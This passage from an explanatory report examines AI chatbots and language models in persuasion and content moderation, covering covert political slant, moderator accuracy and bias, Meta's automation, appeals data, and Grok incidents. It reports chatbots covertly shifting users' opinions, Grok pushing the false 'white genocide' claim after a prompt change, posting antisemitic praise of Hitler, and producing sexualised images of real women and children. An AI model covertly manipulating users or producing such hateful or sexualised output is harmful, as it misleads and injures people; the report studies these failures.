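standard deviations, still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Reaching everyone would have doubled the overall effect, but a fivefold difference would remain.

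A passing mention may contain too little argument to persuade. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers largely by supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

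These results make it less likely that a company could quietly change many people's politics by having its chatbot slip hints into conversations. They are less reassuring about writing suggestions, which don't need to steer the conversation to a political topic because they appear when the user is already writing about one. The user may also type out the argument or adopt it as their own. The first experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a shift of nearly half a point, about as large as the shift from the open conversation, though the topics and questions differed.

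Another part of the field study supports this distinction. In the third week, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented either a positive or a balanced view. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, close to the effect Jakesch's team found on the same subject. Three weeks later, the shift was still 0.10 standard deviations. A chatbot with a hidden slant can therefore change users' opinions for at least three weeks if they spend a whole conversation on the subject.

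Biased autocompletion matters more if people often use it to write about social and political issues, but nobody has published how often they do. It may matter little in routine email, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out. Posts about politics are a bigger concern because other people read them too.

Users may also be less likely to notice slant in a writing assistant than in a chatbot. In the field study, the covert group rated their chatbot slightly more biased than other users did and were less willing to keep using it. In the writing experiments, most people thought the biased suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

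## How accurate and even-handed are language models as moderators?

A moderation system can flag a post that breaks no rule or miss one that does. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how a system treats users. The mistakes can also affect some groups more than others.

### Trained classifiers and written policies

Older moderation systems are mostly classifiers. Developers collect thousands of posts, pay people to label each one as acceptable or not, and train a program to reproduce the labels. The classifier gives each new post a score, and the platform decides how high the score must be before it acts. If the platform changes its rules, people have to label new examples and developers have to retrain the classifier.

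A general-purpose LLM doesn't need this retraining because its policy is written in the prompt, which can be very short. In *Moderating Harm*, Muminovic (2025) asked three models whether a comment contained "cyberbullying, harassment, or harmful language" without defining those terms.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the wording of the prompt can change verdicts in ways its author didn't intend. Muminovic cites earlier research in which LLM moderation was highly sensitive to phrasing. Two platforms that word the same rule differently could therefore get different verdicts on the same post.

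### Why precision falls on a real platform

Muminovic tested the models on 5,080 comments from four YouTube videos that had attracted a lot of abuse. Two people labelled 1,334 of the comments harmful and 3,746 harmless. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that the company has since replaced, flagged 961 of the harmful comments and 83 of the harmless ones. Four measures describe this result:

- Recall is the share of harmful comments that the model flagged: 961 / 1,334 ≈ 0.72.
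- The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flagged: 83 / 3,746 ≈ 0.022.
- Precision is the share of flagged comments that really were harmful: 961 / (961 + 83) ≈ 0.92.
- Prevalence is the share of all comments that were harmful: 1,334 / 5,080 ≈ 0.26.

A precision of 92% sounds reassuring, but it depends on the unusually high prevalence. Muminovic kept only videos where more than 20% of a first sample of comments was abusive. Suppose that on an ordinary platform 1% of 10,000 posts break the rules. With the same recall, the model would catch 72 of the 100 bad posts. With the same false positive rate, it would also flag about 218 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision would be

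72 / (72 + 218) ≈ 0.25

or 25%, so three out of four flagged posts would be innocent. The model hasn't become any worse at judging a post. It just sees many more harmless posts for each harmful one.

The same calculation for all three models gives:

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision if 1% of posts are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 72.0% | 2.2% | 92% | 25% |
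| GPT-4.1 | 84.1% | 3.8% | 89% | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.5% | 9.5% | 77% | 9% |

To reach 90% precision at 1% prevalence without missing more bad posts, Claude 3 Opus would have to wrongly flag no more than eight of the 9,900 harmless posts. Its false positive rate on ordinary posts might be lower than 2.2%, because harmless comments in a heated thread are probably harder to judge than holiday photos and recipes. The 25% figure therefore illustrates the problem but does not predict what would happen on any platform.

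Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that platforms usually estimate their precision by having experts check a random sample of decisions, and that successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Recall is harder to measure because someone has to find the posts the system missed.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested hate speech classifiers on a large scale in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. Trained native speakers labeled a representative sample of 540,000 tweets, drawn from all public tweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022. On average across eight languages, only 0.29% of tweets were hateful. None of the classifiers could catch most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many that weren't hateful. GPT-5.1 did no better, achieving high recall only with very low precision.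 Many of the classifiers' false alarms were rude or aggressive tweets that didn't attack a protected group.

The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at giving a final verdict. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. The share of hateful tweets in that top group would be roughly

0.5 × 0.0029 / 0.032 ≈ 0.045

or one in 22, compared with one in 345 among tweets picked at random. That is far too low for automatic removal, but it makes human review practical. In a simulation, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that reviewers could prevent 80% of engagement with hateful English tweets at a cost of about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, provided they acted soon after a tweet appeared. GPT-5.1 gave only a yes or no for each tweet, so the researchers couldn't use it for ranking in the same way.

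### Does the model apply the rule it was given?

When a platform rewrites its policy, its moderation model's decisions need to change accordingly. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* with three narrow rules, which prohibited offensive wording, harmful intent and practical instructions for doing harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" breaks the intent rule but contains no instructions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B flagged it under both the intent rule and the instructions rule.

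Most benchmarks can't reveal this failure because they combine several rules into one label. Testing each rule separately can miss it too. For example, post A might break the rules on both intent and instructions, post B only the rule on intent, and post C only the rule on instructions. A model that flags every post under both rules is right about two of the three posts on each rule, but it gets both verdicts right only for post A.

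The researchers therefore looked at texts for which two rules required opposite verdicts. On a dataset of real conversations between users and chatbots, GPT-5.2 matched 91% of the original combined labels. But where the rules on intent and instructions required opposite verdicts, it got both right only 17% of the time, and the other three models did so 6–15% of the time. On the other three datasets, the models got both verdicts right in 22–53% of such cases.

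Accuracy under a single rule can be just as misleading. In one set of online comments, GPT-5.2 was 91% accurate on the rule about intent but caught only 33% of the comments that broke it. Few comments broke the rule, so a model could score well by passing nearly all of them. Models tended to apply the rule on offensive wording too broadly, flagging mild, joking or quoted language.

Some of these apparent failures may be errors in the answer key. Zhang and colleagues created the key by having GPT-4.1 score each text on six features, such as how specific its instructions were, and then applying fixed formulas to the scores. On a sample of 200 texts, the majority view of five human annotators matched the key 82% of the time for wording, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions. With agreement this high, errors in the key alone are unlikely to explain a result of 17%. A platform should therefore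 test a new rule on posts that the old rule would have treated differently.

### Do different systems give the same verdict?

How a post is moderated can also depend on which company's model a platform uses. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems. Two were dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, a French AI company, and four were general models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The seventh was Google's Perspective, a specialised classifier.

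The researchers assembled more than 1.3 million sentences from templates. Most combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, often followed by a call for hostility. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so the wording couldn't explain why a system scored one group's sentences higher than another's. The researchers also used smaller sets of neutral and positive sentences to test for false alarms. Each system scored the sentences from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more hateful text.

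| Sentences | Lowest average score | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, about "woke people" | 0.42 (OpenAI's service) | 0.94 (Mistral's service) |
| Hateful, about Christians | 0.59 (GPT-4o and Perspective) | 0.97 (Mistral's service) |
| Hateful, about Asians | 0.63 (Perspective) | 1.00 (Mistral's service) |
| Hateful, with a severe anti-Black slur | 0.81 (Perspective) | 1.00 (Mistral's service and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
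| Positive, about "alt-right members" | 0.00 (GPT-4o) | 0.96 (Mistral's service) |

Scores varied least for attacks on people's sexual orientation, gender or race, and most for attacks based on education, interests or class. Low scores for attacks based on education, interests or class may not be mistakes, because hate speech policies often protect race and religion but not hobbies. But a platform that doesn't write its own policy takes on its supplier's view of who deserves protection.

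The table probably overstates how often the systems would disagree about removing a post, because the systems use the scale differently. Mistral's service flags text that scores above about 0.63, while OpenAI's flags text above about 0.40, so a score of 0.5 counts as hate speech only for OpenAI's service. The general models gave separate yes-or-no verdicts, and the score at which they switched to "yes" varied with the group in the sentence. Fasching and Lelkes chose not to give the models a definition of hate speech, and a detailed policy might bring the models' verdicts closer together.

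Some of the largest disagreements involved slurs in otherwise friendly sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people." When the slur was racial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored such sentences 0.86 to 1.00, while OpenAI's service scored them 0.02 to 0.14. Both approaches are defensible. A slur can be insulting even in a compliment, but a system that always flags slurs will also flag people who have reclaimed the word or are quoting abuse they received.

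Template sentences lack the slang, context and coded language of real posts, and newer models have replaced several of these systems. Facebook, Instagram and X don't disclose which models they use, though Fasching considers it "highly likely" that they use or are considering these models or similar ones, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

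### When systems flag harmless posts about identity

A system that relies on particular words can miss politely worded bigotry while blocking the people that bigotry targets. AutoMod, a tool that the live-streaming site Twitch offers streamers, holds suspect chat messages for review. It uses machine learning, but there is no evidence that it is an LLM. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent AutoMod more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets, using bots on private streams.

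AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments when its filters for discrimination and slurs were at their strictest setting. It missed 93% and 94% on two datasets of mostly implicit hate. When the researchers took 110 hateful comments that it had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs, AutoMod caught all of them.

Twitch's AutoMod also blocked many harmless uses of sensitive words. The researchers had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences built around 20 such terms. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow some sensitive words when the intent is clearly empowering. The sentences were written around trigger words, so AutoMod probably blocks a much smaller share of all educational messages. In the main test, it held "All LGBTQ people should live freely" but let through a message calling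 for separate classes for trans students so that they would "not gross me out".

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked for the same problem in five moderation services, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used seven datasets of online comments, film and television material and other text, and sorted the texts by nine identity groups. Their measure is

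speech suppression = false positive rate for texts about a group / false positive rate for all texts

If a service wrongly flags 6% of harmless texts about disabled people and 4% of all harmless texts, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means the service wrongly flags harmless texts about the group more often than harmless texts overall.

The ratio was above 1 for every group except Christians and straight people, with slight variation between services. The groups above 1 included men and white people, so the services didn't wrongly flag only texts about minorities. The reasons for the flags differed by group and often followed stereotypes. The services tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm, and texts about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent. The ratio doesn't show how many people this affects, since 1.5 could mean 6% against 4% or 0.06% against 0.04%.

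### Political slant from a line in the prompt

The wording of a prompt can also affect which political groups a model protects. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) told six open models to take on invented personas, such as teachers, musicians and activists. Each model first answered a 62-question political test as each of 200,000 personas. The researchers then used the results to select 400 personas with extreme views for each model, and had it judge hateful text or memes in character.

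Overall accuracy hardly changed when models were given political personas, except in one small model that judged memes and lost 6.5 percentage points. But Llama 3.1 70B caught 74% of hateful statements with authoritarian-right personas and 84% with libertarian-left ones, which also led it to flag more harmless statements. These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving accuracy at 79% with the right personas and 78% with the left. Users would still notice the difference, because the share of all statements flagged was 31.5% with the right personas and 36.7% with the left.

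The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. With left-wing personas, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 70% of attacks on liberals and 56% of attacks on Republicans. With right-wing personas, it flagged 51% and 68%, respectively. A smaller Llama model flagged more attacks on all groups when its persona was left-wing, and showed no such partisan split.

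The experiment shows that a fairness check based on overall accuracy could miss a serious bias. It doesn't show that a model without a persona favours either side, and a platform has little reason to give its moderator extreme political views. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, reported no link between a persona's politics and its verdicts on memes. The later study covered more models and added the posts about political groups, where the differences were largest. Gianluca Demartini, who led the research, wants neutral arbiters to oversee such decisions, according to the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026).

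Bias could also come from a model's own training or from the filters its developer adds. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) argue that differences between models reflect censorship in the systems as deployed, not just safety training. An audit should therefore test the complete system with the platform's actual prompt.

### Languages with little training data

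Most of the tests described so far used English, the language for which moderation models have the most training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research showing that multilingual models work substantially better in English than in many languages of the Global South. In one project, native speakers labelled hateful and abusive posts in fifteen African languages, and model performance depended heavily on the language. People also mix languages within a message or write one language in another's script. Training data for either language may not cover such text, and most safety evaluations leave it out.

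Some failures come from the kind of language as well as the amount of data. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) provides tests for Southeast Asian languages with few resources. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports persistent problems with slang and implicit hate, but also mentions another system with stronger results across 17 languages.

More data doesn't guarantee better results either. In the Twitter study, models did particularly badly in non-European languages, but they also did worse in English than in several other European languages. In the simulation, about 1,000 reviewers could greatly reduce exposure to hateful German tweets, while a similar reduction in Arabic would take at least ten times as many. Part of that difference comes from the number of tweets in each language and part from how well the classifiers rank them. A platform that gave both languages the same number of reviewers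 would therefore protect German speakers much better than Arabic speakers.

### Compared with older filters and human reviewers

Despite these failures, platforms still have reason to prefer language models to older filters. Shukla and colleagues gave seven open language models Twitch's guidelines and a set of comments to judge. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful comments, compared with 24% for AutoMod, Twitch's own filter. Even Gemma 2 2B, small enough to run cheaply, did far better than AutoMod. The models also scored higher on a combined measure of precision and recall (0.69–0.79, against 0.34), so they weren't simply flagging everything. The comparison may somewhat overstate their advantage, because the test comments came from public datasets that could have been in their training data, and because a live chat filter has to respond almost instantly.

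LLMs can also come close to human reviewers on some tasks. In the YouTube test, GPT-4.1 matched the final labels on 93% of comments, while the two reviewers' initial labels matched them about 95.5% of the time on average. The reviewers' average follows from how they produced the final labels. They initially agreed on 91% of comments and settled the rest by discussion, so in each disagreement one of them must have matched the final label and the other not. The comparison favors the reviewers because they decided what the right answers were.

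The reviewers and the models both judged each comment without seeing the rest of its thread, which makes sarcasm and group bullying harder to recognise. GPT-4.1 missed mockery such as "every time I see you in the hospital I smile". All three models flagged "Y'all are so toxic", which the reviewers considered harmless. Showing a model the whole conversation might prevent some of these errors, but Muminovic didn't test that.

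Human disagreement limits how high any model can score. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed with each other 70% of the time on offensive wording, 71% on intent and 83% on instructions. Suppose that every post has a correct yes-or-no verdict, and that two reviewers each give it 82% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They would agree when both were right or both were wrong:

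0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70

A perfect model scored against either reviewer would then appear to be wrong 18% of the time. A model that scored much higher than 82% would have learned to copy that reviewer's mistakes.

Many borderline posts may have no correct verdict. Tonneau and colleagues report that even trained annotators agree only moderately on where hate speech begins. They recommend having several people review difficult posts independently, with clear guidelines. Their annotators agreed most about the most extreme hate speech, so automatic removal would be easiest to justify for those posts.

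## What is known about language models in platforms' real moderation systems?

Platforms rarely disclose whether an LLM, an older classifier or a person removed a post, so outsiders can't trace most reported mistakes to an LLM. Company announcements are often vague too. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely more on "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules, without mentioning language models. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta built these tools on LLMs.

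Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits LLMs with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in six months. But it doesn't give the number of harmless posts the LLMs removed.

### When models check other models

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google researchers, shows where platforms can use LLMs in moderation. It draws mainly on published studies, so it doesn't show what Google or any other company actually runs.

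| Stage | What an LLM can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Write or label example posts to train other systems | The labels can pass on the model's own biases |
| Detection | Judge posts that smaller models find ambiguous | Rewording the prompt can change the verdict |
| Review and appeals | Summarise long threads and draft explanations | A fluent explanation can make a wrong decision look right |
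| Auditing | Attack the system with difficult posts and search past decisions for bias | An unannounced model update can make earlier results obsolete |

Using LLMs to label posts can work well. In one project that the researchers cite, three LLMs voted on labels for 48,330 examples of possible media bias, and classifiers trained on those labels did about as well as classifiers trained on human labels. But the way a model is trained affects the mistakes it makes. Models trained mainly to follow instructions tend to miss abuse, while those trained further on human feedback tend to flag too much.

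Kath and colleagues warn of "circular bias", in which a model's errors enter the training data and reinforce themselves. Suppose a model wrongly labels 30 of 1,000 harmless posts as abusive, perhaps because they contain a reclaimed slur. A classifier trained on those labels may learn to flag the same posts. If a model with the same bias then audits the classifier, it may miss all 30 errors. An auditor that misjudged 3% of harmless posts at random would catch about 29 of the 30.

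Meta's moderation models learned from past decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta still has people label samples of its enforcement decisions to estimate precision, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to settle disagreements. As models take over more of the work, they will have fewer new human decisions to learn from.

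Meta has also begun using AI to help measure how common rule-breaking posts are, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). These measurements depend heavily on who labels the posts. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Replacing some of those reviewers with a model could shift the figures again, even if the posts stayed the same.

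### What Meta and TikTok have changed

In January 2025, Meta acknowledged that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. It decided to focus its automated systems on illegal content and severe violations, and had begun using LLMs for a second assessment of some posts before acting on them. By May, it was reporting that LLMs were "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", as quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

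Later that year, Meta reported that weekly enforcement mistakes had fallen by more than 90% since January. Particle's *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* also gives the company's first precision figures, above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram, which means that about one removal in ten was still wrong.

These figures suggest that Meta made fewer mistakes mainly because it removed fewer posts. Even if the share of removals that were wrong had halved, from 20% to 10%, the number of mistakes would have fallen by only half if Meta had kept removing as many posts. For mistakes to fall to a tenth of their former number, removals would have had to fall to

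0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20

or a fifth of their former level. If only 10% of removals had been wrong in January, the fall would have been steeper still. Meta may not have calculated all these figures in the same way, so this is only a rough estimate. But it shows that a company can greatly reduce wrongful removals without getting much better at judging posts.

Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This is consistent with one in ten removals being wrong, because Meta leaves most posts up. The wrongful removals came to about 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months.

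In March 2026, Meta announced plans to deploy the new systems over several years and rely less on outside contractors, but didn't say how many jobs would be affected. In early tests, the AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to compare each system with its most experienced reviewers and to use it only once it consistently beats current methods.

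By June, LLMs had replaced people for roughly half of Meta's moderation requests, and the company planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta had also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, so any outside test of the Gemini-based system would be a poor guide to its replacement.

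In November, Meta employees told The Guardian that the company's moderation AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removes posts it shouldn't. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) reports that one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees also said users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

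Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because 13% is an average. A system could make fewer mistakes on English posts, for example, but more on Amharic ones. Meta's statement doesn't break the result down by language or rule.

Facebook's precision was about 91% in mid-2026, nearly the same as in late 2025, while Instagram's had risen to about 92%. The switch to LLMs therefore hasn't caused an obvious collapse in overall precision. But Meta's figures don't measure recall, and they combine decisions by LLMs, older systems and people, so they don't show which of these improved.

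TikTok has also moved toward automated moderation. In August 2025 it put several hundred moderation jobs in Britain at risk and said that automation already accounted for more than 85% of its removals. That figure includes every kind of automated system, so it doesn't show how much of the work LLMs do.

### Did AI cause the wrongful account bans?

Wrongly banning an account can do more harm than wrongly removing a single post, because the user can lose their photos, contacts and income. In 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had banned them by mistake. The BBC reported that Instagram had wrongly accused some users of child sexual exploitation and restored their accounts after journalists contacted Meta. Meta acknowledged an error affecting Facebook groups but denied a wider problem.

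Meta later disclosed that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 had briefly more than doubled its false positives. It didn't say whether the bug was in an AI system or whether it led to account bans. In November 2026, employees again warned of mass account removals, according to a HuffPost Greece article, *Meta* (Ζώταλη, 2026).

The largest set of independently collected complaints comes from Appeals Centre Europe, which is certified to settle disputes between users and platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It began accepting disputes about account bans in June 2025, and these soon became its most common type. It had received more than 14,000 of them by March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). More than 5,000 were eligible, but the centre could examine the evidence in fewer than 150, and it overturned the ban in 35% of the cases it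 examined.

For each ban, the centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post, or sent only the user's profile description. Without the post, the centre usually decides in the user's favour by default, but its decisions aren't binding, so the account may stay banned.

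Some bans were clearly wrong. TikTok banned a Romanian user for hate speech, but the centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted the decision. But the centre upheld TikTok's ban on a Dutch user who had praised throwing a brick into someone's home.

None of this establishes that AI caused the waves of bans. Many of the people affected blamed AI, and a faulty automated system could ban many accounts quickly, but so could a badly written rule or an ordinary software error. Meta says that people make the final decision when someone appeals against a ban. This safeguard is useful if the reviewer can see the post behind the ban, but Meta failed to supply so many of those posts that it raises doubts about how often reviewers see them. The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions, has agreed for the first time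 to examine Meta's approach to disabling accounts.

### What successful appeals reveal

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that EU users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own appeals systems, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but "automated" covers everything from keyword filters to LLMs.

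Appeals Centre Europe reversed a larger share of platforms' decisions. It made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, but 72% were defaults because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Including defaults, users won about 88% of cases, which mostly reflects whether platforms cooperated. When the centre reviewed the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

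| Platform | Removals the centre overturned | Decisions to leave a post up that the centre overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 55% | 55% |
| Instagram | 47% | 71% |
| TikTok | 49% | 63% |
| YouTube | No figure | 53% |

It would be wrong to conclude that 55% of Facebook's removals are mistakes, because the centre sees only the decisions that people contest. Suppose Facebook removes 10,000 posts and 9% of the removals are wrong, as Meta's precision figure implies. That makes 900 wrongful removals and 9,100 correct ones. People who know they broke a rule are less likely to appeal. If 11% of the wrongly treated users appeal and only 0.9% of the others do, the centre receives 99 justified appeals and about 82 unjustified ones. The share it overturns is

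99 / (99 + 82) ≈ 0.55

or 55%, even though only 9% of all removals were wrong. In this example, 801 wrongly treated users never appeal.

The two percentages can both be accurate if wrongly treated users are about 12 times as likely to appeal as other users. The example doesn't show that Meta's 9% is right, however. The centre and Meta may judge the same post differently, and Meta's figure is worldwide.

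The cases the centre reviewed about posts left up are also a skewed sample. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech and discrimination brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 cases, and they presumably chose posts they thought broke the rules. One of them, digiQ, submitted mainly Slovak hate speech, and the centre agreed with it 84% of the time. This is good evidence that platforms miss clear violations in Slovak, but it can't show what share they miss.

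The centre's funding is another reason for some caution. It started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. RTÉ (2025) reported that fees charged to platforms for each case would fund it from then on. A reputation for siding with users could bring it more cases, and so more fees, though nothing suggests this has influenced its decisions.

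The results suggest that platforms are too strict about some rules and too lenient about others. The centre overturned 65 of 100 removals for restricted goods, a category that includes drugs and firearms, but none of 19 decisions to leave such posts up. For hate speech, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave posts up. Making a platform's systems stricter on every rule would probably catch more hate speech but also wrongly remove more posts about restricted goods.

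### Could people do the work instead?

People post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every quarter. Checking 200 billion of them in that time, at ten seconds each, would take more than a million full-time reviewers, and no platform has ever tried it. Older classifiers already scan most posts, so the choice between LLMs and people mainly concerns the much smaller number that are hard to classify automatically or that users report.

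LLMs have advantages for those posts too. They can respond within seconds, before a scam or a threat spreads, and a company can add capacity in a language without recruiting people who speak it. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but that figure doesn't measure how well the systems moderate each language.

The strongest argument for automation may be the harm that moderation does to the people who do it. Reviewers can spend their working days looking at killings and child abuse. Heer quotes the writer Charles Arthur, who observed that critics object both when people do this traumatic work and when AI takes it over. An LLM could handle the most obvious graphic posts while people reviewed the ambiguous ones. Some people would still have to see disturbing material to decide appeals and label the samples used to check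 the AI's accuracy.

In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who lead the Oversight Board, also see benefits in automation, including fewer wrongful removals and better explanations for users. But they warn that AI still handles sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and that mistakes during a fast-moving crisis could be disastrous. They want Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. If Meta also published separate error rates for LLMs, older classifiers and people in each language, outsiders could check whether its 13% improvement applies to the users whose posts are hardest to judge.

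## What happens when a platform's own chatbot answers in public?

On X, anyone can tag Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, under a post and get an answer in the same thread. Perplexity runs a similar account there. According to *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), most other platforms keep their assistants in private chats, as Instagram does with Meta AI. That may be why research on public replies is almost entirely about X.

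A mistake can spread further in a public thread than in a private chat because people who never asked for the reply can read it. The reply also appears under the name of the platform's own chatbot. The model draws on recent posts, which may be false. Because every reply starts from the same system prompt, one edit by the operator can change the answers in thousands of threads within minutes.

But most replies have few readers. Bobek and colleagues collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. The most damaging failures so far therefore came from changes and product decisions that affected many replies at once.

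### The "white genocide" replies

On 14 May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up the false claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in threads about other subjects. One such reply was to a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). When a user asked why, Grok replied that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily.

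xAI's statement largely supported Grok's explanation, although chatbots can invent explanations for their own behaviour. The company said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed xAI's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

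xAI reversed the change and promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock. Grok's account deleted some of the replies. The failure lasted a few hours, but xAI's statement didn't give the number of replies.

A person at xAI caused this failure by adding the instruction. The model may have made it worse by following the instruction in threads where it made no sense, but outsiders would need the exact wording to tell whether the model misapplied it.

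### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Grok then posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". On 8 July, xAI removed the line, began deleting posts and paused Grok's replies. *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that xAI also said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it.

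xAI later gave a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its statement that an update to other code, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had brought back "deprecated instructions" that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. Musk offered a third explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts part of the blame on users who provoked it.

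All three explanations could be partly right. The "politically incorrect" line and the old instructions were both active on 8 July, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The company's decision in May to publish its prompts helped journalists find the new line. But the published prompts don't include instructions that other software adds later, so publishing them is only a partial safeguard.

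The model also contributed, since the prompt permitted it to be politically incorrect but didn't tell it to praise Hitler. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and that developers first train them on unfiltered online data (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). If he is right, operators can't reliably predict a new prompt's effects by reading it, and would need to run it on a large set of test posts before release.

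### Sexualised images of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photos of real people, and it produced sexualised images of women and children. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* explains that users needed only ordinary photos people had posted online. *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reports that Grok was still producing such images of minors and prominent women on 7 January.

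Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that spread on X. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Vergnolle doesn't explain how the group arrived at it or judged the ages of the people shown, so it is safer to treat the number as an estimate.

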